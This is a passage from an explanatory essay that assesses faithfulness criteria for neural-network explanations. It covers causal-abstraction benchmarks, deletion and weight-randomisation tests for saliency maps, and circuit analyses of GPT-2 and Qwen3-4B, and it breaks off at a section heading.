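In the first experiment, the CAE was close to 0 without the noise test and close to 1 with it. In the second, a and b normally don't affect the output. The backup path becomes active only when noise makes a and b differ, so a test that doesn't change them can't detect it.

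Two of the results for IIA are surprising. In the sixth experiment, swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's prediction, so IIA should detect the fault. In the fifth, the explanations disagree only when m is 1. No input produces that value, and IIA copies values from real runs, so it should miss the fault. Méloux and colleagues don't discuss either result, and relying on them would be unwise.

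The fifth experiment also shows a drawback of the noise test. The noise sometimes pushed the system into unreachable states, which raised the sound explanation's error. The full CAE therefore needed more interventions to tell the two explanations apart than the version without noise did.

The choice of interventions also affected the errors of sound explanations in the gene network. Méloux and colleagues tested a bottom-up version of the CAE, which starts with a random intervention on L and translates it. In noisy conditions, this version gave sound explanations higher errors than the top-down version. It often selected states near the cutoff between "on" and "off", where a little noise changes the translation.

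### How far the benchmark settles the matter

Méloux and colleagues chose systems with simple causal explanations and known alignment maps, and each accepted explanation is a causal abstraction of its system. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether causal abstraction rejects accepted explanations of other kinds, such as Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg or the account of neurons as efficient coders. It supports only the conclusion that, of the measures tested, causal ones are the best at recognising explanations that are causal abstractions.

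Some of the labels are also debatable. In one faulty version of the predator-prey system, births are random but have the same average rate as before. Many biologists would presumably still accept the Lotka-Volterra equations as an explanation of the average populations. But the benchmark counts the equations as invalid, so a measure that accepts them is scored as wrong. Similarly, the unsound explanation in the fifth experiment is right about everything that happens without an intervention.

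Méloux and colleagues set the pass marks after seeing how the measures scored on these systems, so the same systems can't independently test them. An average error can also hide rare mistakes. To study such mistakes, they compiled transformers that rank ℓ numbers and tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. This happens once in ℓ inputs, and detecting the fault took about 2.5ℓ interventions.

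Detecting a fault, however, only means that sound and unsound explanations get measurably different scores. With 15 numbers, the unsound explanation is wrong for one input in 15. If each mistake counts for at most 1, its average error is at most 0.07, which is low enough to pass.

A fixed pass mark can also reject an explanation formed by chaining good ones together. Méloux and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of a chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. Suppose that logic gates explain a chip's transistors with an error of 0.08, and that instructions explain the gates with the same error. Both explanations pass, but if the instructions are used to explain the transistors directly, the error could be as high as 0.16, which counts as invalid.

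They acknowledge that others could dispute their choice of systems and faults, and suggest that future versions include systems from other researchers and perhaps blind evaluations. They also accept that the CAE doesn't rule out contrived alignment maps, which caused the perfect scores on untrained networks. The benchmark hardly tests for this, because it supplies the map. For the gases, the animal populations, the magnetic material and the 6502, the map leaves each measured quantity unchanged.

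### When mistakes cancel out

Even a system with two inputs can be a useful check on a criterion. Suppose a system receives two random bits and is supposed to output their XOR, but it copies the first bit instead. It is right half the time. A false explanation would be that it copies the second bit.

Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit, which matters according to the explanation, and replaces the first with a random one. The system now outputs a random bit, which is still right half the time. Since its average performance hasn't changed, the false explanation gets a perfect score.

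There are at least two ways to detect the mistake. One is to compare the outputs before and after scrubbing for each input separately, since half of them change. The other is to look for the worst replacement that the explanation allows. Choosing the first bit to cause the most errors makes every answer wrong, although a worst case is less informative about how wrong an explanation is overall.

But comparing individual outputs can cause false rejections. Suppose other computations in a network slightly disturb its answers, and the disturbances help as often as they hurt. A good explanation of the network's average performance could leave them out, but it would fail a test that compares individual outputs. A defender of the stricter test can reply that the disturbances are part of what the network does and may matter on other inputs. That is a good reason to reject the explanation as an account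 of every output, but not as an account of average performance.

### Networks built from known programs

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. By construction, the program is the correct explanation of the transformer. But compiled weights don't look much like those of ordinary trained networks, so a criterion that works on one kind of network might not work on the other.

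*InterpBench* (2024) tries to close this gap with 85 transformers trained to carry out computations from Tracr programs, plus one trained on a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the sentence about Mary and John. Training continued until each network had an IIA of 100 per cent on held-out data. Each network also had to reach 100 per cent on a strict version of IIA, in which interventions on parts outside the known circuit must leave the output unchanged. For networks that output a number, a change of less than 0.05 counts as no effect.

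InterpBench is unsuitable for finding false rejections by IIA, because it includes only networks that passed IIA. The procedure also doesn't always produce a usable network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, leaving eight.

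InterpBench is more informative about other criteria. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks, keeping each circuit's size the same but replacing anywhere from one component to three quarters of the circuit. They checked whether a standard sufficiency score ranked the better of two circuits higher. This score compares the whole model's output probabilities with those it produces when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They counted a circuit as better if it matched the model's answers more often on new inputs.

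In comparisons between a known circuit and an altered one, the results depended heavily on the type of ablation:

| Replacement values | Share of pairs in the wrong order, across ten networks |
|---|---|
| Values from other inputs | 0 to 9.3% |
| Average values | 0 to 15.6% |
| Zeros | 0 to 77.2% |

With values from other inputs, the mistakes were minor, and the circuit ranked higher gave the model's answer at most 0.34 percentage points less often on average. The mistakes could be severe with zeros. In one network, the score ranked 71.7 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, and the circuit ranked higher gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. The known circuits gave the model's answer at least 97 per cent of the time, so a gap that large means the score ranked a badly damaged circuit above the known mechanism.

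Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the unfamiliar conditions that ablation creates. The components in the circuit still receive signals from outside it, and zeros may be unlike anything they normally receive. A circuit can then score well because it copes with zeros, even if it isn't the mechanism the model uses. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 cases of persistent misranking, the order became correct in 96. However, their standard for the better circuit also relies on ablation with values from other inputs, which may partly explain why that type of ablation did so well.

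Before testing, they had to prevent another false rejection. InterpBench describes a circuit as a set of components, but their test required a list of connections. Copying only the connections in the benchmark's diagram could leave out signals that the components need, so the correct circuit might fail. They therefore kept every outgoing connection from each component and checked that the results matched the original ones. Keeping every outgoing connection is the fairer test for a circuit defined by its components, though *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that it is weaker than keeping only specific connections, and that most studies use it.

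### A tiny network with thousands of explanations

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one. This suggests a further criterion, that an explanation is faithful only if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively to see whether such uniqueness is realistic.

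One network computed the XOR of two inputs using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- They ran every possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, consistent with the neurons that feed into it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
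- They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to do this with an IIA of 100 per cent, and both formulas had some.

One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron's activity can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if we count any output above ½ as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1½ instead.

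Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of formula matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one formula match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further.

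They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test. If any circuit in the earlier layers also passes, the whole network has at least that many.

A uniqueness requirement would therefore reject every circuit interpretation found in these networks, including any correct ones. Nobody designed the networks, so nobody knows which interpretations are correct, and this doesn't strictly count as a false rejection.

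Some of these explanations don't conflict. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list a formula that combines "A or B" with "not both", and another that combines "both" with "neither". The same neurons represent opposite steps in the two formulas, so the explanations differ only in which level of activity they call "on". Two explanations that assign "A or B" to different neurons can also both be right if the network computes it twice.

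But some of the disagreement is real, and simplicity doesn't settle it. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more component. They discuss two main alternatives. If we only want an explanation to help us predict or control a network, it may not matter that others would do equally well. If we want to know which computation the network performs, we need stricter tests, such as requiring evidence that the parts left out have no effect.

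Stricter tests would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, since each only had to work on its own. They would not always leave a single small circuit, and sometimes they shouldn't. A test that required choosing one of Wang and colleagues' two identical chains would reject the correct explanation, which includes both.

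## Experiments that delete inputs or scramble weights

Researchers have also looked for experiments that can expose a bad explanation when nobody knows the correct one. Many of these experiments concern attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which show the attribution score of each pixel in an image. Axioms are not enough to find bad maps, because a map that gives every pixel the same score can satisfy several of them, including implementation invariance, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

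Two experiments became especially influential. One deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the network's confidence falls. The other replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes.

### Deleting the most important pixels

The deletion test is a version of comprehensiveness for images. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels step by step with a neutral value, such as the average colour, and records the network's score for its original answer. If f₀ is the original score and fₖ is the score after k of L steps, a common summary is

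average drop = [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1)

A large drop in the score counts as evidence for the map. But photographs in the training data don't have grey holes, so the score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the network has lost information it needs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, correctly identified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the damaged images still contained most of the useful information.

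A correct map can therefore do badly on a deletion test. Suppose a network recognises gulls by the gull's own pixels, and a map highlights exactly those. Deleting them leaves a grey patch in the shape of a gull, which the network might still classify as a gull. Deleting the pixels chosen by a random map would scatter grey dots over the whole picture and could easily lower the network's score for "gull" more.

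### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The new networks were trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried information. On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Of the methods tested, only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute a map of scores for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores,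 while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

However, ROAR's scores depend on the data as well as the model. Suppose every X-ray of pneumonia in a dataset carries one hospital's watermark, and a network relies on the watermark alone. A correct map highlights the watermark. After ROAR deletes it, the new network learns to recognise pneumonia from the lungs, and accuracy hardly falls. ROAR therefore gives the correct map a bad score, which is a false rejection. The cause is again redundancy, this time in the data rather than the network.

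Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the map explains, and that redundant features can hide each other's importance. They delete several different fractions of the pixels so that accuracy will drop sharply once a whole redundant group is gone. This doesn't help with the X-rays, because a correct map ranks the lungs low. For models that explicitly select their features, they recommend hiding the ignored inputs before retraining. That would stop the test from rejecting the watermark map, but for an ordinary neural network we would need the map to find out which inputs it ignores. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

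The difference also affects the experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. They generated data with 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only four features contain z, because only the first four entries of a are non-zero. The other terms are noise, with η a single number that affects all 16 features and ε different for each feature. Hooker and colleagues tested the "worst possible" ranking, which puts the 12 features without z first. Deleting those features without retraining quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until informative features were deleted. They concluded that only ROAR, the test with retraining, showed that the ranking was bad.

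The formula suggests another interpretation, because the shared noise is much larger than the signal and a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it. In a simpler case with x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, although x₂ alone contains no information about z. The original model in the experiment would generally use the 12 features to cancel noise, so the drop without retraining partly reflected its real reliance on them. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR showed that a model can learn the label without the 12 features, but not that the original model did not use them.

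ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps but not a hole the size of an object. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps made the results similar. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which may partly explain their success. A preference for smooth maps wouldn't explain why gradients did worse than random deletion, since randomly deleted pixels are thoroughly scattered.

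Researchers were still using ROAR in 2025. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, are both persistently biased towards blurry maps, and recommends using them more cautiously. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so a better score after blurring is suspicious, though not proof of an error, since averaging can make a noisy estimate more accurate.

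### Replacing the weights with random ones

A saliency map that would look the same for an untrained network can't show what a trained one has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remained, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

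The results divided the methods into three groups:

- **Passed.** Gradients changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer.
- **Failed.** Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however many layers were random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.
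- **Mixed.** With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the original.

The result is mixed because integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore remains visible.

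Adebayo and colleagues offered the test as a necessary condition. They recommended rejecting a method only for tasks that depend on something the method ignores, and they did not mean to judge existing methods in general. But other researchers used the test to rank methods and discard those with low scores, which requires it to be more than a necessary condition.

### Why a correct map may stay the same

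#### The images leave little choice

A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. The correct saliency maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the correct maps should differ.

In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from the map for a random network. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation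 highlighted the espresso for a network with about 77 per cent accuracy, but highlighted both halves for a random network.

Yona and Greenfeld knew which object each map should highlight, because a network could not reach high accuracy without using it. Their result is therefore good evidence that the original test had wrongly rejected guided backpropagation as insensitive to the model. The evidence is limited to simple tasks, and a map can highlight the right object without giving every pixel the right score. Plain gradients passed too, so they suspect that a carefully performed test is too weak to choose between methods.

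#### The network has not changed completely

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) give a more general reason for maps to stay similar. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map must therefore give the grass a score near zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

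Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and every neuron in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. Some networks also have "skip connections" that copy signals past a layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have changed only partly.

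#### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues also found a fault in the way the test compares maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Take variances of 1 and C = 0.01. For identical maps, the covariance is also 1 and the term equals 1. For two maps of unrelated static, the covariance is 0 and the term is about 0.005.

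Static therefore passes almost perfectly, although it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions with blurred patches instead, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients on three networks. They admit that this experiment, like other deletion tests, produces unnatural images, so it can't settle which method is better. They recommend using weight randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map. They also cite earlier work by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, in which integrated gradients passed once the comparison accounted for positive and negative signs.

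### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. "Smooth" randomisation averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of an image before the comparison, and randomises from the bottom layer up. Averaging out the noise made gradient methods look worse, as one would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument.

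"Efficient" randomisation doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Using this measure avoids rewarding noise for being unrelated to other noise, but it can reject a correct map for a new reason, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomising the network moved the highlighted region from the espresso to an equally large region on the baboon, with the same scores, the complexity would not change and the result would be 0.

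Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable each version of the test was. A reliable test should give steady results after small disturbances to the images or the network, and different results after large ones. Reliability scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one over 16 combinations of task and methods. Each revision scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16. The gains are modest, and in some settings the efficient version still ranked random maps above maps from established methods.

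Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient now have a confusing record:

| Test | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Fails | Passes |
| Random weights, purpose-built tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | Passes | Passes |
| Covering regions with blurred patches (Binder and colleagues) | Better | Worse |
| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | No better than random | No better than random |
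| Rise in complexity (Hedström and colleagues) | Better | Worse |

When judging whether guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, I would give the most weight to Yona and Greenfeld's result, because only they knew what the correct maps should highlight.

The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier, randomising from the top and ignoring the signs of the scores. The maps had low similarity, but maps of random noise would too, so the test can't support the paper's inference that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

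### Do the metrics measure the same thing?

Tomsett and colleagues evaluated deletion metrics the way psychologists evaluate personality tests. They trained a classifier on small photographs to 86 per cent accuracy and made maps with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps by deleting the most important pixels first, by deleting the least important first, and by correlating pixels' attributions with the effect of deleting each pixel alone. They replaced deleted pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

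They then looked for three kinds of consistency:

- **Between images.** Does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? Krippendorff's α is 1 if it always does and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance.
- **Between methods.** If an image gets a high score with one method, does it also get one with the others?
- **Between metrics.** Do different metrics agree about the same maps?

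The metrics were often unreliable for individual maps, and details such as the replacement colour could change the results significantly. The metrics also did not all measure the same property. We would expect this if they test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues' example of three criteria with three different winners suggests. Inconsistency between images is harder to interpret, since one method may really be better on some images and worse on others.

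In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found a similar conflict in text. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation came last of four on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the classifier changes its answer.

To decide which metrics to trust, they defined a metric's diagnosticity:

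diagnosticity = P(metric prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Since they couldn't know which explanations were faithful, they produced u with attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, and v by giving each word a random score. Of six metrics tested on three datasets and two types of classifier, sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, and those that depend on whether the answer changes did worst.

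*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, both below the 0.5 that random choice would score. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, because Chan and colleagues' definition counts a tie as a failure. "Soft" versions of both metrics, which remove only part of each word's representation according to its importance, scored 0.529 and 0.462 respectively.

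Diagnosticity also depends on the assumption that attribution methods beat random scores. Hooker and colleagues cast doubt on this for images when they found that gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random. If the same were true of some text classifiers, a metric that correctly detected it would have low diagnosticity. The comparison may also favour comprehensiveness. One of the methods that produced "faithful" explanations scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing for groups of words.

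A better comparison needs firmer grounds for calling one explanation more faithful than another. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) looks for such grounds by editing language models. It also extends diagnosticity from word scores to explanations written in sentences.

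## Accepted circuits in trained language models

Researchers can also get firmer grounds for an explanation by studying one behaviour of one model with many kinds of experiment. The best-known example is the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which explains how the model finishes the sentence about Mary and John.

This explanation is less certain than the design of a chip or a compiled program, because nobody built GPT-2 to work this way. If a criterion rejects the circuit, the criterion may be wrong or the circuit may be incomplete.

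### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences like the one about Mary and John from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gives the recipient's name a higher raw score (logit) than the giver's in 99.3 per cent of these sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56.

The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A head "attends" to the words it takes information from. The circuit contains 26 heads and works in three steps:

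1. **Find the repeated name.** Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its earlier position. Induction heads do the same by another route, with help from previous-token heads.
2. **Suppress it.** Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") stop the heads in the next step from attending to "John".
3. **Copy the other name.** Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

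Wang and colleagues checked the last step by calculating what a name-mover head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They also predicted that if the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The result is good evidence for the circuit because it doesn't depend on any of the formal criteria, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

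The remaining heads in the circuit are eight backup name-mover heads and two negative ones. Both kinds cause trouble for the criteria.

#### Backup heads

Ablating all three name-mover heads should have ruined the model's performance, but the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added to the circuit the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation. Four of these had closely resembled name movers before it, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

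This is the case of Suzy and Billy's rocks in a real network, since the name movers normally supply the answer and the backups would supply it if they didn't. The name movers get a comprehensiveness score near zero, which is a false rejection if the explanation only claims that they supply the answer in ordinary runs. Both kinds of head pass subset-relative minimality, and circuit completeness requires the circuit to include the backups. A circuit that passes must therefore include heads that normally contribute little to the answer, and none of the scores depends on which heads the explanation describes as active and which as backups.

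Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer in language models recalling facts, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

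Such self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of importance. If a layer adds 3 points to the right answer and a later layer makes up 2 of them when the first is removed, ablation measures an effect of only 1 point.

#### Negative heads

The two negative name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and then lower its score. Removing them improves the model's performance. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers (the parts of a language model that process each word position separately) similarly lower the score of the model's top-ranked next word.

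A test of whether removing a part hurts performance will reject the negative heads, even though the model's actual score can't be explained without them. A test that rewards the best performance will score a circuit higher if it omits them. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the size of the difference in performance between circuit and model, regardless of which does better. But errors can then cancel, for example if a circuit omits one head that adds a point and another that subtracts a point.

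This may be part of the reason for an odd result. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller, "naive" one that had no backup or negative heads:

| Test | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, gap from the model's lead of 3.56 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Circuit completeness, removing random sets or whole classes of heads | Small gaps | Much larger gaps |
| Circuit completeness, removing sets chosen to make the gap large | Gaps up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

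The naive circuit is closer to the model on sufficiency, although it leaves out heads that Wang and colleagues had good reason to include. Only the test of circuit completeness detects the missing heads.

The full circuit fails circuit completeness too, since the definition requires a small gap for *every* subset, and a gap of 3.09 is 87 per cent of the model's lead. The damaging subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of them. They took the result as a sign that their explanation was incomplete, which seems right. Still, circuit completeness is a demanding criterion here. Each removal of heads may activate new backups, so a complete circuit would have to include every head that any combination of removals could activate. It would then describe how the model responds to damage as well as how it does the task.

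Every head passed the test of subset-relative minimality, but the threshold was low. Some heads passed despite changing the lead by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

### Doubts about the scores in 2024

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed ways of ablating parts of a model and found that sufficiency scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the method determines what task the circuit must perform.

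Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit by replacing the heads outside it with averages that preserve the sentence's grammar, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. If they had used zeros instead, the circuit would also have to supply whatever grammatical information the other heads normally provide. Rejecting the circuit for a low score would then be a mistake if the claim is that it chooses the name, but not if the claim is that it can finish the sentence by itself.

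Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Synthetic circuits, which had been written into the model, matched the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria only to varying degrees.

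This difference may arise because the discovered circuits are incomplete or include unnecessary parts, in which case the tests work. Or it may arise because trained networks have backups and weak, overlapping parts that synthetic ones lack, in which case even a perfect description of a trained network could fail. The results for synthetic circuits don't show which explanation is right, because they show only that a correct description passes the tests in networks without these complications.

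### A circuit for in-context learning

A much larger circuit from November 2026 makes the second reading more plausible. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how language models pick up an arbitrary rule from examples in a prompt. The prompt might contain several complaints labelled "bar" and several compliments labelled "foo", then end with an unlabelled complaint. The model answers "bar", although nothing in its training gave the word that meaning.

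They examined three models with three to four billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, the process works roughly as follows:

1. At each label, about 20 "writer" heads store the class of the preceding sentence. This acts as a key, and the label itself is the value stored under it.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads do much of the work of computing the class of the new sentence.
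3. About 90 "reader" heads look for labels whose key matches that class and copy them.
4. "Copier" heads in the last six layers turn the result into scores for the possible answers, together with late MLP layers.

A "gate" signal and about two dozen "brake" heads regulate the process. The gate signal indicates that some label has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers mostly attend to the first word of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The brake heads lower the score of the most recent label, which corrects the readers' bias towards it. They resemble GPT-2's negative heads.

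Gao and Gao separated the roles of keys and values with two kinds of swap. When they exchanged the two labels throughout a prompt, the answer changed, and the values at the labels in the readers' layers carried 86 per cent of the effect. When they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with another of the opposite class, the keys carried the effect. Replacing the original sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference.

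They also set the weights of a three-layer network by hand to follow this design. The network produced the right answers, and damaging the gate affected it much as it affected Qwen. This shows that the proposed parts are enough to do the task, but not that Qwen uses them.

#### How much of the behaviour the heads preserve

Gao and Gao measured the model's preference as a margin, the natural log of the right label's probability minus the natural log of the wrong label's. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

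To test sufficiency, they kept the named heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt. They did this only at the end of the prompt, so the keys and values formed normally. The test therefore covers how the model reads them but not how it stores them.

They began with 67 heads and added 12 after testing the others individually. The larger circuit of 189 heads also includes 110 that they found when they used meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. These are the resulting margins in nats:

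| Heads kept at the end of the prompt | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin, but the figures in the table come to 49 per cent for the first kind of label and 59 per cent for the second. Either way, the named heads do far better than random ones.

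The 189 heads more than double the intact model's margin. Many of the late heads left out of the circuit suppress the right answer, so removing them makes it more likely. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that it includes everything the model needs there.

The larger circuit does worse, however, on Wang and colleagues' measure of sufficiency. The 79 heads miss the intact model's margins by 0.28 and 0.47 nats, while the 189 heads miss them by 0.89 and 1.26. This is a false rejection if the claim is only that these heads are enough to retrieve the right label, since overshooting the margins doesn't change the label. But the rejection is correct if the heads are supposed to account for the model's confidence, because the explanation leaves out many of the components that reduce it.

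#### The choice of replacement

These scores depend heavily on what replaces the missing heads. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the original 67 heads did no better than random heads or none at all. The averages were so far from the heads' normal output that the later layers received inputs unlike any they had received in training.

Even closely matched substitute values can make a circuit look better than it is. In an early version of the test, the substitutes for each prompt came from the same prompt with a different pair of invented labels. The underlying rule was the same, so the substitutes helped the circuit, and the 79 heads seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on the first kind of label. After Gao and Gao corrected this, the same heads did 0.28 nats worse than the intact model.

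With meaningful labels, the model's answer depends partly on the examples and partly on what the labels mean. The part that follows the examples contributes 2.87 nats to the margin. The 189 heads come within 0.16 nats of this when the replacement values come from other prompts, but overshoot it by 0.97 nats when they are averages. Whether the circuit matches the model closely or poorly therefore depends on which replacement values are used.

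#### Why Gao and Gao give up sparse minimality

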